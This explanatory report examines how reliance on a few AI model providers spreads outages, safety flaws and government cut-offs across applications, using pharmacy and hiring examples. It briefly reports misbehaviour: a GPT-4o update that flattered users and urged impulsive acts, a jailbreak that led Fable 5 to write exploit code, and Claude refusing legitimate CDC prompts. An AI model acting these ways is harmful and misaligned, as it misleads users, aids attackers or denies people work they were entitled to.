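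A developer may also spend months adjusting a system prompt until one model follows it reliably, and the backup model may interpret the same words differently. If the firm has fine-tuned the first model, the backup provider has no equivalent. The backup model will still respond, but nobody has tested the application as thoroughly with it.

### What happens to safety during an outage

During an outage, a model gives no harmful answers. The pharmacy's customer sees an error message and can phone a pharmacist. The safety problems come from the steps people and software take to keep the service running.

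A backup model has different safeguards. It may answer a question about taking a second tablet that the main model would have referred to a pharmacist, or refuse one that the main model would have answered. The contract terms also differ. If the firm's main model were Claude and its backup were Google's Gemini API, switching during an outage would immediately put the firm under terms that forbid medical advice. Developers therefore have to check the backup provider's usage policy before an outage.

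Failover also interferes with enforcement. The backup provider has no record of the alerts a user has already set off, so someone who was one alert away from a block at the first provider starts again at zero. This happens even if a gateway passes on the user's safety identifier, because the identifier doesn't include the alert history.

When OpenAI cuts off an organisation for breaking its rules, the organisation's requests fail. Failover software that treats every error as an outage will then send the forbidden requests to another provider. Developers can avoid this by checking the error codes and switching providers only for timeouts and server faults, but software that switches on every error is easier to write.

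An application's own safety filter can fail in an outage. Many developers send each message to a separate moderation service before passing it to the model. When that service is down, the application can *fail closed*, refusing all messages until the filter comes back, or *fail open*, continuing without it.

The cost of failing closed is easy to calculate. Suppose the model and the filter each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently:

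| | Application unavailable, per year | Running without its filter, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fails closed | 87 hours | 0 |
| Fails open | 44 hours | 44 hours |

Failing closed doubles the downtime, which customers notice immediately. They usually can't tell when a filter is missing, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to fail open and may never hear about the consequences.

There are no well-documented public cases of an AI application running without its safety filter because a moderation service was down. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because users would see a normal answer and developers would have little reason to publish the logs.

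Cloudflare's outage is the closest documented parallel, and its products failed in several different ways on the same morning:

- On its newer system, the broken bot filter stopped traffic altogether.
- On its older system, traffic continued, but the filter gave every request a score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots ended up blocking many real people.
- Its login service refused people who tried to sign in, so nobody got in unchecked.
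- Its email filter kept delivering messages without one of its sources of information, and detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

Only the email filter failed partly open, which is sensible when the result is some extra spam. The same choice would be harder to defend for questions about overdoses. The pharmacy's firm could instead keep a crude filter on its own server for emergencies. While the better filter is down, the assistant could answer questions about opening hours and send everything about tablets to a pharmacist.

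Customers also improvise during outages. Some websites could get back online by changing their DNS records to bypass Cloudflare, but they then lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether temporary fixes had become permanent. At the pharmacy, someone might paste a customer's question into a personal chatbot account. The answer could be good, but the exchange would bypass the system prompt, the filter and the logs.

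### What financial regulators do about critical suppliers

Banks worry about shared suppliers more than most businesses do, because one supplier's failure could stop payments at many banks on the same day. Regulators used to deal with this risk through the banks, which had to manage their own suppliers. The EU and the UK can now supervise some suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to have an exit plan for services that support critical functions. A bank that runs such a function on a rented model therefore has to register the contract and plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors also name suppliers that are critical to the whole sector, taking into account how many firms depend on them and how hard they are to replace. They can inspect these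 suppliers, make recommendations and impose daily fines on those that withhold information.

The supervisors published their first list on 18 November 2025, the same day as the Cloudflare outage. The list includes 19 companies, among them the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare, so it covers model providers only in part. Supervisors can ask AWS how it would keep Claude running on Bedrock, but they have no equivalent power over Anthropic when it supplies a bank directly. They would also have to go through the bank to ask about a data centre in Memphis.

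The UK's regime for "critical third parties" came into force the same month as the EU's. It applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, which must map their own suppliers, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents. These requirements would address hidden dependencies quite directly, but in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

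The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies but can't bind companies or governments. In its October 2025 report on AI in finance, it examined banks' reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI and found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring that reliance.

These regimes are mainly about keeping services running. A bank can pass a failover test when its second model takes over promptly, even if that model answers questions the first would have refused.

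## Can one safety flaw spread to every application on a model?

A flaw in the model is harder to notice than an outage because the applications keep running. Suppose an update makes the model agree with people too readily. The pharmacy's assistant tells a customer that a second sleeping tablet sounds reasonable, a homework tutor praises a wrong proof, and a bank's help desk agrees with a caller who has misread a contract. The three developers share only the model, and none of them has changed any code.

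### An update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that behaved much like this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make well-rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. Each change in the update had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thinks together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

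The company's standard tests looked good too, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update based on the positive results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this model was a danger to ordinary users.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Whether the update also reached other companies' applications depended on the model name in their code. OpenAI's two accounts discuss only ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that developers could also request "chatgpt-4o-latest", which always pointed to ChatGPT's current model. Applications that used this name almost certainly got the flattering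 version, but any that requested a *snapshot*, a dated version that stays the same, should not have received it.

### Faults that a fixed version doesn't prevent

A snapshot keeps the model's weights unchanged, but not the computers that run them. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the Claude API among the affected services, so these bugs reached customers' applications.

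One bug degraded requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, usually a small percentage of them but 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 for about ten days.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. It explains that Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chips and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Two requests to the same model can therefore run on different machines, so a developer who repeated a request after a bad answer might have got a good one and blamed chance. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs. These bugs affected quality rather than safety, but the two overlap in a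 pharmacy, where a model that misreads a leaflet may miss a warning.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate changes. One was a new line in the system prompt that told the model to be less wordy, which hurt its coding. Anthropic removed the line after four days. Customers who used Claude through the API were unaffected because the faults were in Anthropic's own applications.

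Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but didn't undo the last of the changes until 20 April. Its staff were using different builds from the public, and its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026). An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found that the agent was doing less research before it edited files.

| Incident | Where the fault was | Did it reach API customers? |
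|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's training | Almost certainly, if they used the name that followed ChatGPT |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | The servers | Yes |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic's own applications | No |

These incidents are the best evidence from real use that one change by a provider can reach many applications. Neither company measured how much harm followed in those applications.

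### When the provider retires a model

A snapshot protects a developer from surprise updates only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three for a specialised variant, but may give only about two weeks for a preview model. If safety or compliance requires it to retire a model faster, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. A developer may therefore have the least time to test a replacement when the old model turns out to be dangerous.

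OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December 2026, six months after it notified customers. Every application that still uses the snapshot will need another model. If the pharmacy's firm still uses it, the firm will have to check again that the assistant sends people to a pharmacist, reads leaflets properly and refuses what it should.

Testing for rare mistakes takes many questions. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000 and the new one to three. If the firm tries 300 questions on the new model, it has a 41% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41). With 1,500 questions, the chance falls to about 1%. A large software company can run that many, but a firm with ten employees may try only thirty. OpenAI also scheduled its testing tool, the Evals platform, to close on 30 November, and pointed customers to another one.

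Retiring models also makes applications more alike. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Applications that ran on six different models in September could all run on one by the end of the year and share its weaknesses.

### How a better tool can give worse results

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where a farmer who plants only one crop can lose everything to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do damage even if the shared algorithm never suffers an unexpected failure.

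An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same three applicants. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Carl 0. Chance decides which firm picks first. When a firm's own staff rank the applicants, they mistakenly put Ana last, behind Ben and Carl, 30% of the time. Otherwise they get the order right. A screening tool that both firms can buy makes the same mistake only 15% of the time.

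If both firms rely on their own staff, both overlook Ana 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both buy the tool, both overlook her whenever the tool does, which is 15% of the time.

| | Chance that nobody hires Ana | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 9% | 5.55 for each firm |
| One uses the tool | 4.5% | 6.38 with the tool, 5.18 without |
| Both use the tool | 15% | 5.25 for each firm |

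Each firm is better off with the tool whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. They then hire worse people on average than they would if neither had bought it. The tool makes half as many mistakes as the staff, but nobody is left to correct them.

The effect disappears if the tool is accurate enough. Both firms would gain from sharing it if it overlooked Ana less than 9% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows only that a tool can be more accurate than the human evaluators and still cause this harm. The result also depends on how ranking errors arise, and under one standard model of these errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

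Their numerical examples show small losses. With three firms and four candidates, the average value is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another case the loss is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

The hiring result carries over only partly to the pharmacy, because the second firm can still hire Ana, whereas a customer who asks an assistant about a tablet usually gets only one answer. Suppose 100 applications each have their own model, and each model has a 2% chance of a bad update in a given year. On average, two applications go wrong each year. If all 100 share one model with the same 2% chance, the average is still two, but in most years none go wrong, and in a year with a bad update all 100 do.

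This bunching is worse if harm grows faster than the number of affected applications. Pharmacists, for example, can handle a few extra callers but not a hundred times as many. Bunching also matters when people rely on one application to catch another's mistakes.

### When every system fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what monoculture does to the people on the receiving end. They were interested in people whom every system fails, such as an applicant whom all employers wrongly reject. Their measure is

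H = (share of people whom all systems fail) ÷ (share expected if the systems failed independently)

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If the three pairs don't overlap, every candidate gets at least two offers, even though each company makes just as many mistakes. If the companies' mistakes were independent, 0.8% of such candidates (0.2³) would be rejected by all three. If the companies all reject the same 20%, that is 25 times as many.

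Bommasani and colleagues expected shared components to raise H. H generally rose when they trained several simple models on the same loan or census records, but the results were mixed when they built several systems on one large pretrained model. For photographs, systems trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on a shared model. Retraining all of the shared model's weights usually led to fewer common failures than adding a small layer on top, though retraining can weaken safeguards, as described earlier. These experiments used public datasets, not working products.

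Toups and colleagues tested services that companies sold between 2020 and 2022, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of texts, three services that classify writing as positive or negative had error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%. All three misclassified 6.5% of the texts, about 22 times the 0.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

When Amazon's service improved, it corrected 303 of its mistakes on these texts, but none were on texts that both competitors had also misjudged. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, items that every other service got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the improving service could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. The services were real, but the texts came from standard test sets, and the systems were much simpler than today's chat models.

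In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan, who himself helped start the debate, think people worry too much about exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though monoculture changes which ten. They also argue that a monoculture could still have the benefit of diversity if a company combined several algorithms into one. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose better candidates than separate ones did, but they doubt that building one is always practical.

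Their argument about numbers works for hiring, where jobs are limited, but not for advice about medicines, where any number of customers can get the right dose. If a flaw makes every assistant misread the same leaflet, more people are harmed, because a customer who asks a second pharmacy gets the same wrong answer.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If applications used models from different companies, a mistake by one model might not appear in the others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer.

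In the first collection, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which had more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A developer who chooses the best model from each of two providers may therefore get less variety than expected.

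Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because a good exam question has one especially tempting wrong answer. Faulty questions can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that flaws in the test explained some of the agreement.

Work from 2026 points the same way with other tasks:

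- On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Some of this is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but human forecasters typically reach only 0.1 to 0.3.
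- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both got 15 of them wrong, and chose the same wrong answer on ten. Both models tended to give these wrong answers consistently when asked again. The sample is small, and the result for one of the Claude models could have been chance.

All of these studies measured how accurately models answered test questions or made forecasts. None tested the models' safeguards or examined a finished application. However, some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so different providers' safeguards can also share gaps.

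In the test closest to real use, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate CVs for job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of models, around 20% got none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable. The employers hired the best people when they all used the newest models, even though those models more often made the same mistakes, so accuracy sometimes matters more than variety.

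### What a second model can catch

Many developers have a second model check the first one's answers. Suppose the pharmacy's firm does this with 10,000 multiple-choice questions about medicines, and each model gets 10% of them wrong. The second model approves an answer if it would have chosen the same one.

| | Models err independently | Models share many errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model's wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
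| Questions the checker also gets wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers it passes | 33 | 300 |

The left column assumes that the checker picks at random among three wrong answers. The right column assumes that the checker is also wrong on half of the first model's errors, and that the two then agree 60% of the time, the figure from Kim and colleagues. The checker still catches 700 errors, so it is worth having, but it misses nine times as many as the firm would expect from independent models.

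Adding more models may not help. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the correct models were often outvoted.

A checker is more useful if it fails in different ways from the model it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that differences in how developers made two models help to predict how often they fail together. A checker that isn't a language model differs more. For example, a short program that compares the dose in an answer with the medicine's leaflet doesn't share the model's errors. It will miss wrong answers that contain no number, but a pharmacist will catch many of those.

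### One repair for every application

Central control also lets a provider fix a flaw everywhere at once. OpenAI reversed the flattering update without any of ChatGPT's 500 million users having to install anything. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, had changed the system prompt to reduce the problem by late Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

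Software that people run on their own computers is much harder to repair. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch or had versions of Windows too old to receive it.

A single algorithm may also be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every employer uses the same one, an investigator can trace a discriminatory result to its ranking. With ninety algorithms, the result depends on how they interact. The same applies to the pharmacy's assistant. If forty applications on one model start to ignore leaflets in the same week, the cause is probably the model.

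But a provider can repair a flaw centrally only after noticing it. OpenAI took two days to recognise a personality change that users could see in nearly every conversation. Anthropic's first server bug lasted a month because most answers were fine. A flaw that appears only when somebody asks about a second sleeping tablet could last much longer, because the provider sees few such requests and doesn't know which answers were wrong.

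A fast repair can also spread a mistake, as Cloudflare's bot-filter update did. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to introduce changes gradually so that a mistake would affect fewer people at first. This makes sense for a new line in a system prompt, but if attackers already know about a jailbreak, releasing the fix gradually leaves most applications exposed for longer.

A repair reaches different applications depending on where the provider makes it. If OpenAI retrains a model to fix a flaw, an application that uses an old snapshot keeps the flaw until its developer switches to the new version. If OpenAI instead changes a classifier that checks requests to both versions, the repair protects applications on both at once, but any harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake will also fail on both.

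## Who can force a provider to cut off its customers?

A provider that can repair every application at once can also switch them all off, and it may be forced to. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strict classifiers described earlier. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

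Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report.

- On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
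- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, all US companies or federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The order affected many more people than it covered, because a model provider knows little about the people who use applications built on its model. Even a safety identifier doesn't reveal who a user is. The pharmacy chain knows its customers' dates of birth but probably not their nationalities. To obey the order without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have needed a nationality check in every application that used the model.

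Some companies may have to build such checks. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export." The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular leading AI model. It advises companies to determine which staff and contractors are foreign nationals and whether they can reach such a model, even indirectly through an internal tool.

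### Was the order justified?

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model behind a filter, so anyone who got past the filter could have gained access to that ability. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to take it at its word.

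Officials also thought Anthropic had been slow to cooperate. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing special. All eight of the other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. It said several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, foreign attackers could get the vulnerabilities and exploit in Amazon's report from other models despite the order.

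Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report, including the government, could easily check the claim. Anthropic also says that government testers found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the order is hard to explain by the strength of the safeguards alone. But three days after the launch, nobody could be sure how broadly the technique would work, and Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

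Anthropic objected to the decision, but even more to how the government made it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants the process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no provider could release anything.

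The fix was the new classifier described earlier, which blocks nearly every use of the reported technique but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic regards what it blocks as routine defensive work that fell within the company's safety margin. The government's intervention therefore changed how a developer's code review tool built on Fable 5 behaved, without any contact with the developer: the older Opus 4.8 now answered more of the tool's requests, even ones Anthropic considered low-risk.

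### What happened to the applications

After 12 June, applications that specified Fable 5 could no longer use it. Anthropic's other models kept working, so developers could switch to Opus 4.8 under the same contract. The damage was probably limited, because few companies could have built a finished product around a three-day-old model. Greenberg Traurig's guide singles out businesses whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Those businesses would have moved to Fable 5 within hours and lost it the same week. Anthropic's two posts about the episode don't give the number of applications that stopped working.

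Renting Fable 5 through a cloud platform did not protect customers from the cutoff. A copy of Claude on Amazon's computers can keep running through a fault in a Memphis data centre, but a legal order applies to the model wherever it runs. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services, it said it would bring the model back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", so customers there may have waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

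The cut-off also lasted roughly 150 times as long as Claude's outage in September. Companies planning for failover usually assume it is good if a request still reaches the main model, but in June such a request might have been an illegal export. The law firm told companies to look for old model names, fallback rules and secondary platforms that might still send requests to a suspended model. It also warned them to check their customer contracts and industry rules before moving work to another model.

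### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

Four months earlier, another part of the same government had demanded that Anthropic control a customer less. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account.

The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets.

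Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban at the Pentagon and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had monitoring software that gave each prompt a risk score, but the software couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second would have treated it as essential to national security.

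After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

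| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down, along with the wider bans | Upheld, by two judges to one |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes, in breach of the First Amendment | No |
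| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No; nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | Yes; a company can be one without bad intentions |

The California ruling depended on an unusually weak government case. The government gave its official reasons in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to its model inside military systems, and the government later backed away from that claim. The government also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told the company that the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, as had Anthropic, which had offered to help the Pentagon switch. She found the additional penalties illegal.

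The appeals court deferred more to the military. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A contract clause can't shut down a model, and Anthropic couldn't do it remotely, but a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem by adjusting the agency's access, and nobody suggested malice, but a refusal in the middle of a battle would be more serious.

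Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military can't make plans that depend on a critical supplier if that supplier keeps some control over lawful uses of its technology. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

The appeals court's reading of the law could matter to every provider with a usage policy. The 2018 act covers attempts to "deny" the use of a system, and the majority took that to mean simply declining to allow something, which is what a usage policy does. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who objected that on this reading any contractor poses a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. She thought Congress had meant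 to stop covert sabotage. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, backed Anthropic in the case.

The dispute has been neither settled nor finally decided. After the California ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

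A developer's choice of model can depend on who its customers are. If the pharmacy's software firm also sold an assistant to the military, it might have to keep Claude out of the military product while using it in the pharmacy's.

### Pressure from a supplier

Companies that supply computing power, like governments, can have power over a provider. In May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new kind of supply chain risk.

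It is unclear whether the lease itself contains any such clause, and a post on X is not a contract. SpaceX may not need one, since the notice terms described earlier let it end the lease in 2027 without alleging wrongdoing. Even a threat to end the lease could influence what Anthropic permits, and customers might never learn why a rule had changed.

The same deal may already have hurt a different group of customers. The night before Anthropic announced it, Musk's AI company, xAI, told developers that it would retire eight Grok models in less than two weeks. One developer had just spent time and money moving to one of those models. Willison wondered whether the models had been running in Colossus 1. If so, xAI's customers lost them to free up machines for Anthropic's customers. Nobody has confirmed this.

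### Government access before release

The June order came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that took a voluntary approach. The executive order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. It doesn't require anyone to hand over a model, and it states that it creates no licensing system, according to a summary on Mondaq.

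On 26 June, OpenAI complied with a nominally voluntary government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It told customers that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the delay that Anthropic had not been a special case.

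*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that these steps amount to licensing. It argues that a request isn't voluntary when the last company to displease the government lost its newest models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the technology industry, reaches much the same conclusion. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), went further, saying that the White House was deciding which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

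The denial may be literally true, since OpenAI agreed to wait. We don't know what would have happened if it had refused, so these two cases can't establish how binding the system is. They do show that a provider's launch date, and therefore its customers' plans, can depend on discussions that don't include those customers.

Customers can't look up the rules, because the administration finished its framework for pre-release access in early August and didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. A British bank that plans to build on the next Claude or GPT can't tell whether it will get the model in the same month as its American competitors.

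### A provider's power in someone else's hands

Concentration makes it easy to cut off many applications at once. Without it, a government that wanted to stop ten thousand applications would have to find them, write to each developer and defend each decision. Because there are so few large providers, it can write to three companies instead. This is an advantage if a model turns out to be dangerous, and it is the strongest argument for treating providers as a chokepoint. But someone with a bad reason, or a reason they won't make public, can use the chokepoint just as easily.

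The government demanded looser limits on Claude in February and tighter ones in June. Both demands concerned controls that Anthropic had designed for its own purposes, and application developers had no say in either case. Even if the pharmacy's software firm trusts Anthropic's judgment about medicines, it also has to trust everyone who can put pressure on Anthropic.

A cut-off is visible, but Conner worries about demands that are harder to notice, such as secret instructions about what a model may say as a condition of its release. He also imagines the government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. He presents both as possibilities, not as things that have happened. Secret instructions would be especially hard to detect, because a developer would see only that the model's answers had changed.

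### Proposed limits

Most proposals accept that a government needs some power to stop a dangerous model, and try to restrict how it uses that power.

Just Security argued that the president couldn't have made approval compulsory through the executive order alone, because that would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The June order against Anthropic avoided this problem by using existing export control law. Conner wants Congress to write a specific, temporary power to restrict a model, with safeguards: mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The safeguards would apply whichever law the government relied on. He calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts.

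Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the security tests classified but publishing the threshold, in computing power or capability, that brings a model under review. A developer would then at least know whether the rules apply to it. The article also cites two bills. One would require transparency and independent audits, and the other would require the Commerce Department to tell leaders in Congress when it receives a report of a serious AI incident.

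Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. Each technique would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would make it harder to recall a model over something trivial, and harder for a provider to dismiss a serious report. But a strict scale would hurt the companies that are writing it, so a regulator would need its own experts to check the scores.

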